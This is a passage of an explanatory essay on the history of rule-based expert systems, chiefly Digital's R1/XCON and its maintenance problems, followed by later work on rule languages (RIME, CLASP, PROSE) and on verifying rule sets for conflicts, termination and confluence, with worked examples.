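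The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that the people who normally configured systems did not work out. The experts were very impressed and recommended that Digital start using R1 in at least one of its plants. Early use seemed to support the recommendation. By April 1980, according to McDermott, experts had checked R1's output for more than 300 further orders and rejected only nine.

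Digital introduced a form for reporting problems in May 1980, and by the end of the year all its assembly plants in the United States were using R1. From May to December, the people supervising R1 filed reports on about 40% of orders. This disturbed many at Digital, who had expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the test.

The 40% is not the error rate of R1's rules. McDermott says that the problems fell fairly evenly into five classes:

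- an incorrect description of a part in the database
- an incorrect rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as somebody had entered it
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report

Only incorrect and missing rules were faults in the rule set. If the classes were equal in size and each report concerned one problem, these faults affected about 16% of orders. Including mistakes in the database raises the figure to 24%, still well below what Digital had expected. These are rough estimates that exclude any errors the supervisors missed.

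McDermott explains that R1 was still inexperienced at the end of the test because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. His figures support this. In the 20 sample runs, about a third of the rules ran on every order and another third did not run at all. Many of R1's rules covered situations that rarely arose, so 50 orders could not have tested them all or revealed every exception that still needed a rule.

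The test was also less reassuring than people took it to be. Twelve mistakes could have affected as many as 12 of the 50 orders, or 24%. R1 got those orders right after the corrections, which showed that the corrections worked but not how R1 would do on the next 50. By June 1980 the average order also had significantly more parts. Because of the rewrite, R1's rules that summer were different from the set the experts had tested, though McDermott does not suggest that this caused any of the problems.

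Some complaints were about things R1 was designed to do. In July 1980 a plant manager said that R1 would be more useful if it did not always fill in incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. This shocked McDermott, because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. But a plant that received an incomplete order assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams showed parts the plant did not have. The developers therefore made R1 configure such orders a second time, leaving out anything that depended on a missing part. The experts in 1979 had checked whether the configurations were correct, not whether a plant could use them.

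McDermott worried that R1's supporters still expected it to become free of errors, as they would expect of a finished program. He preferred to compare it to a human expert, who never finishes learning and occasionally makes mistakes.

### "Quite easy" to extend, but "convoluted"

One of the two main lessons in McDermott's April 1980 report is that refining and extending the knowledge in a production system "is quite easy". He based this on experience with splitting rules. Changes seldom had harmful side effects, and any that did occur usually stayed within one subtask. He thought this was because most of R1's rules responded to the presence of something, such as an unassigned disk drive, rather than to its absence.

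The additions later in 1980 gave McDermott better evidence, because R1's designers had not planned for them. It took less than a month of one person's work to make R1 configure incomplete orders twice. McDermott said that this ability and the ability to handle customers' special requirements needed "virtually no change to the rules already there". The work did not depend entirely on him, either. Digital's new maintenance staff, some of whom had almost no programming experience, took about three months to become proficient in OPS5. In October 1980 two members of Digital's group extended R1 to another computer, the VAX-11/750.

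McDermott and Steele, in *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints*, explain how R1 came to accept special requirements. Suppose a customer plans to add equipment later and wants a module in a particular slot to leave room for it. R1 stores this request in working memory, and new rules respond to it. One rule takes the module out of the list before R1 works out the best order for the modules. Others put the module in its slot when R1 reaches the right box and backplane. The old rules then carry on with the rest, since they respond only to the current state of the configuration, not to how it came about.

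The developers had considered redesigning R1 to handle special requirements, because these could affect almost any part of a configuration. Instead, they added 87 rules and changed about 20, or roughly 3%, of the existing ones. McDermott and Steele conclude that there are "no necessary interdependencies" among R1's rules, because each rule defines the situations in which it can run.

This conclusion is too strong. The developers changed the 20 old rules because those rules would otherwise have run before the new ones could take control. The power-supply rules depended on each other in a similar way. McDermott had also grouped the rules by subtask, partly so that he could leave out conditions that R1's earlier work should already have met. Such a rule is safe only if the earlier subtasks still leave the configuration in the state the rule depends on. The evidence does support the weaker claim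 that a developer who understood R1's subtasks and its special-case strategy could add a great deal to the system with very little change to the existing rules.

McDermott based his less favourable judgement on the OPS5 rewrite. R1 had absorbed hundreds of rules he had not anticipated, but it contained duplication, groups of rules that one general rule could replace, and "some cases of doing easy things the hard way". He concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit was likely to make a knowledge base "convoluted" and therefore harder for maintainers to understand. Both the time the rewrite took and the size of the reduction surprised him.

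Only 150 of the eliminated rules point to convoluted growth. They made up about a fifth of the old rule set, which was little more than a year old and had mostly one author. Of the other eliminated rules, the 100 that ended subtasks were a design mistake from the start, and the 50 that looked up information became unnecessary because the language improved.

The two judgements are compatible because they concern different jobs. To split a rule, an engineer has to understand one mistake and the few rules near it. The special-case strategy is easier still, because the old rule can stay as it is. But every exception adds a rule that later readers have to compare with its neighbours, and nothing in the procedure prompts anyone to look for a general rule that could replace several of them. McDermott thought that developers had to build such systems gradually, since the experts' knowledge emerged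 gradually, and could make them much more intelligible by rewriting them once they had a fuller picture. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

In January 1981 Digital's own group took over all further development. Its next task was to extend R1 to the PDP-11, a larger and less tightly constrained family of computers that McDermott had been relieved to avoid at first.

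## XCON, 1981 to 1989: maintaining 6,200 interacting rules

Digital's own engineers maintained XCON from January 1981 and had to update it as the company released new computers and parts. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of these changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. They write that XCON's performance was satisfactory but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to change.

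### Learning to maintain the system

Polit's article *R1 And Beyond*, based on a talk he gave in 1983, describes the handover from inside Digital. Carnegie Mellon delivered a system of about 750 rules in 1980, and Digital found that the rules had to be corrected and extended. The group that took on this job consisted mostly of engineers with no expertise in AI, and nobody in it knew OPS4, the language of the delivered version. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system alone.

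The language was probably the smaller part of the difficulty, since according to McDermott new staff could learn its successor in about three months. They presumably spent the rest of the year learning the hardware and how the rules worked together.

Digital faced the same staff shortage with XSEL, a related expert system that helped sales staff prepare orders. XSEL passed each order to XCON, along with any special customer requirements. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after a second system, so Digital had to train others. It then set up a formal programme with a fourteen-week introductory course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems. Digital wanted to produce people who could support its systems, not AI researchers.

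Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. But he was pleased with how XCON had turned out, because people with no previous experience of expert systems had made it part of the manufacturing process. "The only problem was the time required for them to learn how", he wrote. XCON then had 2,500 rules, well under half its size in 1987.

### Growth, accuracy and savings

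Barker and O'Connor, members of Digital's team, looked back on a decade of this work in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of University of Auckland course notes that cites their article, gives XCON's rule count for September 1988.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980, on delivery | About 750 | Polit |
| About a year later, when Digital's group could maintain it | About 1,000 | Polit |
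| 1983 or 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

Some of this growth came from adding new computer models. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, XCON gained support for the VAX-11/730 and the PDP-11/23+ in 1982, and by November 1983 it could configure every system Digital sold in significant volume. The last increase in the table is harder to interpret because Digital was rewriting XCON in a new language at the time, and the same knowledge can take a different number of rules in a different language.

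XCON was useful throughout this period. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, another set of course notes. This accuracy can't be fairly compared with the 40% of orders that had problem reports in 1980, because many of those reports did not concern R1's rules.

Middlesex's notes put the savings at $25 million a year, while Auckland's give Digital's own figure as about $40 million and add that the system cost many millions to develop. Both estimates depend on what mistakes would have cost Digital without XCON, which an outsider can hardly check. XCON was worth keeping by either figure, but the savings don't show how hard it was to maintain.

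XCON changed often, largely because Digital's products did. Polit writes that the maintainers continually updated it to accommodate new options. According to Bobrow and colleagues, practical expert systems relied mostly on canned tactics because reasoning from first principles was too slow for large problems. XCON's rules likewise recorded what to do with particular kinds of equipment, so when the equipment changed, an engineer often had to change the rules too.

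### A rule with fourteen conditions

Auckland's notes reproduce an XCON rule called R1a-unmounted-ubx-options, translated into approximate English. Because the RL02 disk drive has removable disks, the rule puts it at the top of a cabinet that holds only disk drives. The rule's fourteen conditions serve several purposes.

| What the conditions do | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Identify the current stage of the work | 1 |
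| Exclude five models of computer | 2 |
| Make the rule wait until other work is finished | 3, 5, 11 |
| Find a suitable drive, controller, cable, cabinet and space | 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 14 |
| Check that XCON has not already connected the drive or its controller | 7, 10 |

If all fourteen conditions hold, the rule marks the drive as configured and the space as used. It also records the drive's position and its connection to the controller, and adds labels to the diagram for the technicians. Other rules choose the exact cables.

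Clancey had found a similar mixture in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism. In the XCON rule, conditions 3, 5 and 11 mainly concern the order of the work. Condition 3, for example, requires every drive on another channel, the IDC bus, to have been placed already.

Suppose an engineer adds a new IDC drive to the parts database but forgets to write a rule that places it. In any order that includes the new drive, condition 3 never becomes true, so the RL02 rule never runs, and the RL02 drive isn't placed either unless another rule places it. The RL02 rule itself is correct. An engineer who reads it can see that IDC drives must be placed first, but not which rules should place them.

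New computers create a different kind of work because of the list of excluded models in condition 2. A new computer is not on the list, so the rule applies to it by default. Somebody has to decide whether it should, and decide again for any other rule with a similar list.

Most of R1's rules had responded to the presence of something, which McDermott thought helped to prevent side effects. Five conditions of this rule (3, 5, 7, 10 and 11) instead require something to be absent. Auckland's lecturers chose the rule to illustrate complexity, so it may not be typical of XCON, but it shows that such a rule can depend heavily on other rules that it does not name.

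### When two exceptions apply at once

XCON's rules could also conflict. R1's special-case strategy could not choose between two satisfied rules if neither was more specific than the other. In an invented example, one engineer writes Rule A for placing disk drives, and others later add Rules B and C as exceptions to it.

- Rule A: IF a drive has no place, THEN put it in the middle of the cabinet.
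- Rule B: IF a drive has no place AND its disks are removable, THEN put it at the top, where the operator can reach it.
- Rule C: IF a drive has no place AND it is heavy, THEN put it at the bottom, so that the cabinet does not tip over.

| Drive | Rules satisfied | Rule that runs | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, fixed disks | A | A | No other rule applies |
| Light, removable disks | A and B | B | B is a special case of A |
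| Heavy, fixed disks | A and C | C | C is a special case of A |
| Heavy, removable disks | A, B and C | B or C | A criterion that neither rule mentions |

*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) defines "more specific" exactly, and the definition explains the last row. For these rules, it means that one rule is more specific than another if every drive that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Rule B is therefore more specific than Rule A. Neither Rule B nor Rule C is more specific than the other, because a light drive with removable disks satisfies B but not C, and a heavy drive with fixed disks satisfies C but not B.

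The interpreter may then fall back on recency and prefer the rule with the newest fact, using time stamps like those described in the University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*. Suppose XCON records on cycle 10 that the drive has no place, on cycle 11 that its disks are removable, and on cycle 12 that it is heavy. Rule B's newest fact is from cycle 11 and Rule C's is from cycle 12, so Rule C runs and the drive goes at the bottom.

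If XCON had recorded the weight first, the drive would have gone at the top. That order might depend on two much earlier rules that look up the drive's description. An engineer who swapped those rules for an unrelated reason would change where XCON put the drive without editing Rules A, B or C.

Another method, used in the rule language RuleWorks, is to base a rule's specificity on the number of tests in its conditions. Rules B and C each have one more test than Rule A, so they tie with each other. If Rule B had another test, such as one checking that the cabinet has a door, it would take precedence over Rule C even though that test has nothing to do with reach or weight.

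OPS5 did not let engineers write a better criterion for such cases. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) point out in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that a developer could only choose between two built-in methods of conflict resolution. Their system, also written in OPS5, turned astronomers' observing plans into detailed instructions for scheduling the telescope.

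The usual repair is a fourth rule for heavy drives with removable disks, which is easy to write once somebody has noticed the conflict. To notice it, the engineer who added Rule C would have had to know about Rule B and realise that one drive could satisfy both. If Rule A had ten exceptions, each based on a different fact, there would be 45 pairs of exceptions to consider, though some pairs might never occur in a real drive.

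### How many rules could affect one another?

XCON's 6,200 rules form 19,216,900 pairs (6,200 × 6,199 ÷ 2). An engineer who spent a minute on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to check them all. The number of pairs is an upper limit on the pairwise checks needed, and most pairs probably did not interact.

In 1980, R1 grouped its rules into subtasks of about eight rules each, which kept most rules from competing. If XCON had kept that average in 1987, only about 21,700 pairs of rules, or roughly one in 900, would have shared a subtask. An engineer adding a rule would have had to compare it with only the few others in its subtask to find conflicts like the one between Rules B and C.

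That calculation leaves out interactions between rules in different subtasks. For example, the RL02 rule depends on whichever rules placed the IDC drives, even if they ran in another subtask. Some effects also occur only when three or more rules interact, so an engineer could check every pair and still miss them.

Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed a way to narrow the search in their system. They draw an arrow from one rule to another if a fact that the first rule adds could match a condition of the second. Two rules can affect each other and a rule can affect itself, so n rules can have at most n² arrows, or 38,440,000 for 6,200 rules. The researchers measure how tightly the rules depend on one another by the proportion of possible arrows that appear.

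A rule that removes a fact needs different treatment. In the Hubble system, one rule recorded that two exposures could be merged, and another deleted this record under certain conditions. Any other rule that required such a record might then not run. To find the rules at risk, a maintainer would look for those that depend on the same source as the deleting rule.

The arrows show which rules a change might affect with some set of data. The effect in a particular case also depends on the facts and on conflict resolution. In 1987 Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool that would draw the arrows, so they could not say how much it would help.

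### Could anyone predict what XCON would do?

Soloway and colleagues wrote in 1987 that XCON was increasingly difficult to change, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that no engineer could predict its behaviour. Yen and colleagues later called its maintenance "a nightmare", although they worked at Texas A&M University and the University of Southern California, not at Digital, and the rest of their account closely follows the 1987 one. They blame the difficulty on rules whose functions and roles nobody had specified clearly.

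A first-hand account of the problem comes from the Hubble system, not XCON. After eight months of operation, the system's designer handed it over to a programmer with little experience with the project. Lindenmayer and colleagues considered the case of a maintainer adding a rule for merging exposures. The existing merging rules were easy to find because they were all in one file, but working out what else the new rule might affect was "a formidable problem" for someone who did not know the structure of the rules well. Experienced maintainers might do better, as Polit's account of Digital's staff suggests.

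Digital's staff also changed about 60 rules a week while XCON continued to perform satisfactorily, so they almost certainly had some idea of what their changes would do. They need not have foreseen every effect, because an engineer can change a rule, run the program on some orders and correct whatever goes wrong, much as McDermott did in 1979. This requires a fairly good idea of how the change will affect related rules and a way of noticing mistakes elsewhere.

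Engineers could find out how XCON would configure a single order by running it, which was much quicker than reading 6,200 rules. Prediction mattered for orders that nobody had run yet. There is good evidence that engineers could foresee enough to keep XCON useful, but no evidence that anyone could tell from the rules alone how it would configure every order it might receive.

### RIME

Because XCON was getting harder to maintain, Digital developed a new rule-based language, RIME, and rewrote the system in it as XCON-in-RIME. In the old system, a rule's conditions could mix facts about the hardware with instructions about when to do the work, as the RL02 rule shows. RIME was meant to separate the two, so that maintainers could read the control knowledge, which determines what the program does next, without extracting it from rules about drives and cabinets.

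With such a separation, the three placement rules, A, B and C, could each propose a position for the drive instead of placing it. A separate rule could compare the proposals and choose the bottom of the cabinet for a heavy drive, even if its disks are removable. Another could then place the drive. The order in which the facts arrived would no longer matter, and a maintainer who disagreed with the choice would know which rule to change.

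Engineers using RIME still had to decide which choice was right. They could also miss conflicts, though a conflict is easier to find when the program compares all the proposals for a drive together.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), citing a 1988 chapter on RIME by Judith Bachant, who co-wrote the 1987 assessment, reports that Digital's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. Digital therefore developed ways to divide the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise. This would reduce how much each person had to know, but it would also make the connections between modules more important, because a specialist in disk drives might not know what the specialists in cabinets were changing.

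Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's "potential for enhanced maintainability" while Digital was still writing XCON-in-RIME. They could compare how the two languages organised knowledge and argue that one should be easier to change. But they could not yet see how easy the finished successor was to maintain after several years of new products and staff changes, which had made the old XCON difficult.

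Even an improvement in practice would have been hard to attribute to the language, because cleaning up the rules, as happened during R1's rewrite in 1980, could have made XCON easier to maintain in any language. A fairer comparison would have had equally experienced engineers make the same changes to a tidied version of the old XCON and to the new one, then recorded how long they took and how many faults appeared later.

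CLASP, the language that Yen and colleagues developed, makes the choice between competing methods explicit in a way that is easy to follow. For each operation, such as placing a drive, an engineer writes several methods and specifies how the program should choose between them. By default, it goes through three steps:

1. It removes any method that an engineer has declared less preferable than another one still in the running.
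2. It removes any method that is less specific than another.
3. If several are left, it takes the one that an engineer defined most recently.

If the placement rules were CLASP methods, an engineer could declare that C is preferable to B, and a heavy drive with removable disks would always go at the bottom. Without that declaration, step 2 would remove Rule A, and step 3 would choose between B and C based on which was written last. The outcome would no longer depend on the order of the facts, but it would still depend on the order in which the rules were written, which neither rule mentions. Yen and colleagues argue that CLASP makes rules more predictable and illustrate its maintenance benefits with a simple example, but they did not test it on a system of XCON's size.

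### COMPASS and PROSE

GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company, worked on maintainability using existing development tools that combined several styles of programming. Its large, complex expert system COMPASS helped staff maintain an electronic telephone exchange. Prerau, Gunderson and colleagues (1990) report in *Maintainability techniques in developing large expert systems* that they developed several techniques for making such a system understandable and maintainable, and used them successfully in COMPASS. This approach was less drastic than Digital's, and developers could adopt it without waiting for a new language. However, using the techniques successfully does not by itself show that they made later changes easier.

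AT&T's PROSE moved further away from XCON's design. It configured telephone equipment, including the DACS IV-2000, a machine of up to nine large frames that connects digital telephone lines. Wright and colleagues estimated that 40% to 50% of Digital's product knowledge changed each year, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast. The developers could not control when these changes came, and salespeople had little use for a configurator that could not handle a new product.

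An XCON rule specified an action to take in a particular situation. PROSE stored its product knowledge in a language called C-Classic, which described what a valid product looked like. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots for two kinds of circuit board: boards for DS1 lines, a standard type of digital line, and boards that monitored the signals. C-Classic included these two rules about the shelf:

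- The number of DS1 boards is at most 7 minus the number of monitoring boards.
- The number of DS1 boards is the number of DS1 lines divided by 28, minus the number of common boards, which supply power and connections.

If a customer wants 196 lines on a shelf with one common board and two monitoring boards, the second rule requires 196 ÷ 28 − 1 = 6 DS1 boards, but the first allows only 5. PROSE detects the contradiction, explains it and lets the user decide which requirement to change.

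The order in which PROSE applies its rules doesn't matter, because each rule only narrows the range of possible answers and can't overwrite another's result. This is close to the conditions Stefik and colleagues had described in 1982, under which a program can apply its rules in any order. In the disk-drive example, however, the first rule to run determines where the drive goes, leaving the others no drive to place.

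C-Classic also compared the descriptions with each other when it loaded them, so engineers could find some contradictions before PROSE processed any orders. Wright and colleagues liken this to a programming language that rejects text where the program needs a number. The checks made the developers confident about changing the product knowledge. When AT&T made sweeping changes to the DACS IV-2000, the developers updated the knowledge base without altering the programs that managed the data or searched for configurations. The changes then reached the sales, engineering and customer service versions at the same time.

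These checks could find inconsistencies in the knowledge, but not every error. If an engineer wrote that the shelf had eight slots, and no other description disagreed, PROSE could accept a shelf that the factory could not build. C-Classic was deliberately limited. It had no general way to express "or" or "not", though an engineer could add tests written in the programming language C. Wright and colleagues had no major problems with these limits on AT&T's products, but XCON's RL02 rule, which had five conditions that tested for the absence of something, would have been hard to express in C-Classic alone.

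PROSE also needed control knowledge. For the DACS IV-2000, the knowledge base was only 15% of the code. To produce a price quotation, an ordinary search program looked for configurations with one frame, then two, and so on, because customers usually wanted the fewest frames. Programmers could see the search order in that program's code, and the product descriptions did not have to include it.

The developers' experience is some evidence that keeping the two apart makes frequent changes easier, but they did not compare the time taken or errors made with those of a rule-based version. PROSE also had a smaller task than XCON in important respects, with only thirteen types of frame and up to four shelves or modules in each. It had been in use for less than three years when Wright and colleagues described it, having processed its first order in August 1990. After about the same time in use, XCON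 had 2,500 rules, and Polit was calling it dependable.

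## ONCOCIN, CHECK and Starburst: checking a set of rules before it runs

C-Classic could compare PROSE's product descriptions when it loaded them because the language was deliberately limited. Ordinary IF-THEN rules have no such limits, but researchers still looked for ways to check the rules themselves for contradictions, gaps and redundancy without waiting for a wrong answer. This is called verification. Validation means testing whether the running system gives acceptable answers on real cases, as the blind test of MYCIN did.

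### A table of every combination

Motoi Suwa, Carli Scott and Edward Shortliffe described an early verification program in 1982. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on cancer chemotherapy. The program grouped rules that drew conclusions about the same thing, tabulated the combinations of conditions in each group, and looked for conflicting, redundant, subsumed and missing rules.

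A small table is easy to fill in by hand. Suppose the parcel office now has these five rules for choosing a route:

- Rule P: IF the destination is overseas AND the parcel contains a battery, THEN the route is sea.
- Rule Q: IF the destination is overseas, THEN the route is air.
- Rule R: IF the destination is overseas AND the parcel is heavy, THEN the route is air.
- Rule S: IF the destination is not overseas AND the parcel contains a battery, THEN the route is road.
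- Rule T: IF the parcel contains a battery AND the destination is not overseas, THEN the route is road.

The rules test three yes-or-no facts, which makes eight combinations.

| Overseas | Battery | Heavy | Rules satisfied | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | P, Q, R | Sea and air |
| Yes | Yes | No | P, Q | Sea and air |
| Yes | No | Yes | Q, R | Air |
| Yes | No | No | Q | Air |
| No | Yes | Yes | S, T | Road |
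| No | Yes | No | S, T | Road |
| No | No | Yes | None | None |
| No | No | No | None | None |

The first two rows contain a conflict, because the same parcel satisfies rules with different conclusions. Rules S and T are redundant, since they differ only in the order of their conditions. Rule Q subsumes Rule R, because every parcel that satisfies R also satisfies Q and both rules send it by air. The last two rows have no rule, so the program would have no route for an ordinary parcel that stays in the country.

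A person still has to decide which of these findings are mistakes. Rule P may be a deliberate exception to Rule Q. R1's special-case strategy would run P first, so a checker that ignored conflict resolution would report many of R1's intended exceptions as conflicts. The empty rows may also be deliberate if the clerk hands ordinary domestic parcels straight to the postman. In a medical system, some empty rows would describe patients who cannot exist, such as a pregnant man.

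Rules S and T record the same route, so their redundancy causes no error until one of them changes. If an engineer later changes Rule S to send batteries by rail without knowing about Rule T, the two rules will conflict. MYCIN could also count the same evidence twice when its rules overlapped.

A table of this kind does not show the order in which rules run. For the parcel office's original four rules, the table for routes would show that Rules 2 and 4 conflict over a hazardous parcel going overseas. The table for wrapping would contain only Rule 3, which requires waterproof wrapping for parcels going by sea, and nothing in it would look wrong. Neither table would show that, when Rule 4 runs last, a parcel can travel by air in wrapping meant for sea transport.

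### Dead ends, unreachable conclusions and circles

Lockheed's CHECK program extended the search to faults in chains of rules. A dead end is a condition that nothing can satisfy, because no rule concludes it and the expert system never asks the user about it. An unreachable conclusion in a backward-chaining system matches neither a goal nor a condition of any other rule, so the interpreter never tries the rule that draws it. In a circular chain, establishing a fact requires the fact itself.

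A spelling mistake can cause two of these faults at once. If Rule 1 concludes that a parcel is "hazardus" and Rule 2 tests whether it is "hazardous", Rule 2 has a dead end and Rule 1 has an unreachable conclusion. Each rule looks reasonable on a quick read, and testing a parcel without a battery would not reveal the mistake.

Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, report that CHECK could help a knowledge engineer find many programming errors before testing began. It also flagged possible missing rules, including some that both the engineer and the expert had overlooked, and charted the dependencies among the rules. The researchers had used it on a wide variety of knowledge bases.

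MYCIN's Rule 112 could form a circle with three other rules. Such a chart would have let an engineer see the circle when adding the rule, before any patient's case reached it. The engineer might still have kept Rule 112, since it could be useful whenever the organism's identity was already known from another source.

An unplaced IDC drive could block XCON's rule for the RL02 disk drive, and a checker would have had more trouble finding this problem. It would have needed a list of IDC drives and a requirement that some rule give each one a place, because it could not find the missing rule just by comparing the words in the existing rules.

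### Termination

Tools such as CHECK look for suspicious patterns, whereas database researchers set out to prove something about what a whole set of rules would do. *Implementing Set-Oriented Production Rules as an Extension to Starburst* describes how Widom, Cochrane and Lindsay added production rules to Starburst, an experimental database system at IBM's Almaden Research Center. These rules define operations that the database carries out automatically when certain events occur or conditions are met. A bank clerk who changes one balance may therefore set off a series of further changes without asking for them.

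In 1992 Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein published methods for analysing Starburst's rules before they run. They looked for three guarantees:

- Termination: the rules always stop.
- Confluence: the rules produce the same final state of the database whatever order they run in.
- Observable determinism: the user sees the same actions in the same order, whatever order the rules run in.

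A set of rules can be confluent without being observably deterministic. For example, if two rules each display a message and change nothing else, the final data are the same in either order, but the user may see the messages in a different sequence. A set can also be observably deterministic without being confluent. This happens when two rules overwrite each other's results but display nothing, so their order changes the final data but not what the user sees.

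To check for termination, the analysis uses a triggering graph, in which each rule is a point and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the first may set off the second. Lee and Ling (1999), in *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, give an example with a real loop. One rule raises an employee's salary whenever the employee's allowance goes up. Another raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. The graph has an arrow in each direction between the two rules, and a single pay rise in the accounts department would start an endless series of salary and allowance increases.

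If the graph has no cycle, the rules must stop. If they ran forever, at least one would run infinitely often, because there are only finitely many rules. Some rule with an arrow pointing to it would have to keep setting it off, and would therefore also run infinitely often. Following the arrows backwards in this way would eventually lead to a rule already visited, so the graph would have a cycle.

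How useful this is depends on how carefully the arrows are drawn. Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, describe the Starburst method as a shallow comparison between what one rule does and what another responds to. They illustrate the problem with rules for a bank:

- Bad-account: IF an account has a balance below 500 and an interest rate above 0%, THEN set the rate to 0%.
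- Raise-rate: IF an account has a rate between 1% and 2%, THEN set the rate to 2%.
- SF-bonus: IF more than 1,000 customers live in San Francisco, THEN add 1 percentage point to the rate on those customers' accounts that have a balance above 5,000 and a rate below 3%.

Bad-account and raise-rate both test the interest rate and both change it. The Starburst method therefore draws an arrow each way, finds a cycle and cannot guarantee that the two rules stop. Baralis and Widom also consider the value each rule writes. Raise-rate sets the rate to 2%, which can set off bad-account if the balance is low. But bad-account sets the rate to 0%, which cannot set off raise-rate because that rule requires a rate between 1% and 2%. With the same two rules, there is now no arrow back and so no cycle.

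Their method does this mechanically by combining one rule's action with the other rule's condition and looking for a contradiction. It also shows that SF-bonus and bad-account cannot affect each other, because SF-bonus changes only accounts with more than 5,000 and bad-account applies only to those with less than 500. But SF-bonus can trigger raise-rate by raising a rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. The graph for all three rules is a line from SF-bonus to raise-rate to bad-account.

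In this system a rule runs again only if new data have satisfied its condition since it last ran. SF-bonus can run only once, because none of the three rules changes the number of customers. Raise-rate can run at most twice, once on the original data and once after SF-bonus, and bad-account at most three times. The three rules will therefore stop after at most six runs, whatever is in the bank's accounts.

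### Confluence

The same three rules can leave a customer with two different interest rates. Take a San Franciscan with a balance of 6,000 and a rate of 1.5%, just after the bank has gained its 1,001st customer in the city:

1. If raise-rate runs first, the rate goes to 2%, and SF-bonus then takes it to 3%.
2. If SF-bonus runs first, the rate goes to 2.5%. Raise-rate no longer applies, and the rate stays at 2.5%.

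The rules always stop running, but they are not confluent, so an employee who read them could not tell the customer which rate to expect without knowing how the database chooses between rules.

Two rules commute if running them in either order leads to the same state. Baralis and Widom prove that a rule set is confluent if every pair of its rules commutes. Two different rules are certain to commute if neither can make the other's condition true or false and neither changes the effect of the other's action. The theorem holds because, when every pair commutes, swapping two neighbouring steps in a run doesn't change the result, and repeated swaps can turn any order of the same steps into any other.

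| Pair of rules | Passes Baralis and Widom's test | Can the order change the final rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-account and SF-bonus | Yes | No |
| Bad-account and raise-rate | No | No |
| Raise-rate and SF-bonus | No | Yes |

The middle row is a false alarm. An account with a balance of 300 and a rate of 1.5% satisfies both rules. If bad-account runs first, it sets the rate to 0%. If raise-rate runs first, it raises the rate to 2%, and bad-account then sets it to 0%. The customer gets no interest either way, but the pair fails because raise-rate can affect bad-account's condition. The Starburst method would also reject the first pair, since both rules change the rate.

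A program could check all 19 million pairs of XCON's rules. After that first full check, a week's 60 changes would require rechecking only about 370,000 pairs. If every pair commutes, the whole set is confluent, so interactions among three or more rules need no separate check.

XCON and R1 would both have failed the test, though, because their developers meant the order of some rules to matter, as with R1's two rules for power supplies. Baralis and Widom leave conflict resolution out of their analysis. They accept that their requirement may seem strong, but argue that it can be weakened only if rules have priorities or the system has a more sophisticated way of choosing between them.

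If the bank gives raise-rate priority over SF-bonus, the San Francisco customer always gets 3%. The analysis can point an engineer to the pair of rules, but it can't determine whether the bank intended 3% or 2.5%. A confluent set of rules can also be wrong, because it may reach the same incorrect result whatever order the rules run in.

Work of this kind came mostly from database research. Baralis and Widom knew of little research on rule analysis for traditional expert systems such as those written in OPS5, and they thought termination and confluence mattered less there. This seems fair for termination, since an engineer who sees a configuration program looping can stop it and look for the cause. It is less convincing for confluence, because XCON's maintainers had to deal with rules whose results depended on order. A list of the pairs that did not commute would have given them places to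 look, even if many of those pairs were intentional.

### Why safe tests reject harmless rules

No method of checking can remove all the false alarms, because termination is undecidable. This means that no procedure can correctly determine, for every set of rules, whether the rules will stop. Rules that can keep adding facts can imitate any computer program by using the database as the program's memory. A procedure that could always determine whether the rules stop could therefore determine whether any program stops, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

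The same problem arises in checking confluence. Suppose a set of rules simulates a program, and an engineer adds two more rules that run only when the program finishes. One records the route as sea and the other as air, each overwriting any earlier value. If the program finishes, the final route depends on which of the two rules ran last. If it never finishes, there are no final states to compare. Deciding whether these rules are confluent would therefore require deciding whether the program finishes.

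Both proofs depend on memory that can grow without limit. If a program has only a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, a computer could in principle check what the rules do from every possible state. The parcel office is small enough for that, but the number of states doubles with each extra fact.

Researchers therefore use safe tests. A set of rules that passes is certain to have the property, while a set that fails may or may not have it. Lee and Ling complain that the original triggering-graph test is simple but rejects too many rule sets that do terminate, because it ignores the rules' conditions. Their example is a single rule that sets itself off. Whenever a pair of numbers (X, Y) enters a table and X is 1, the rule adds (Y, 0).

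1. A user adds (1, 1). The first number is 1, so the rule adds (1, 0).
2. The first number of the new pair is also 1, so the rule adds (0, 0).
3. The first number is now 0, and the rule does nothing.

The graph has an arrow from the rule to itself, so any test that looks only for cycles must reject the rule. Yet the rule can fire at most three times in a row. Lee and Ling follow the rule around the cycle, combining its conditions at each step, until the conditions contradict each other. They can then replace the cycle in the graph with a path of limited length.

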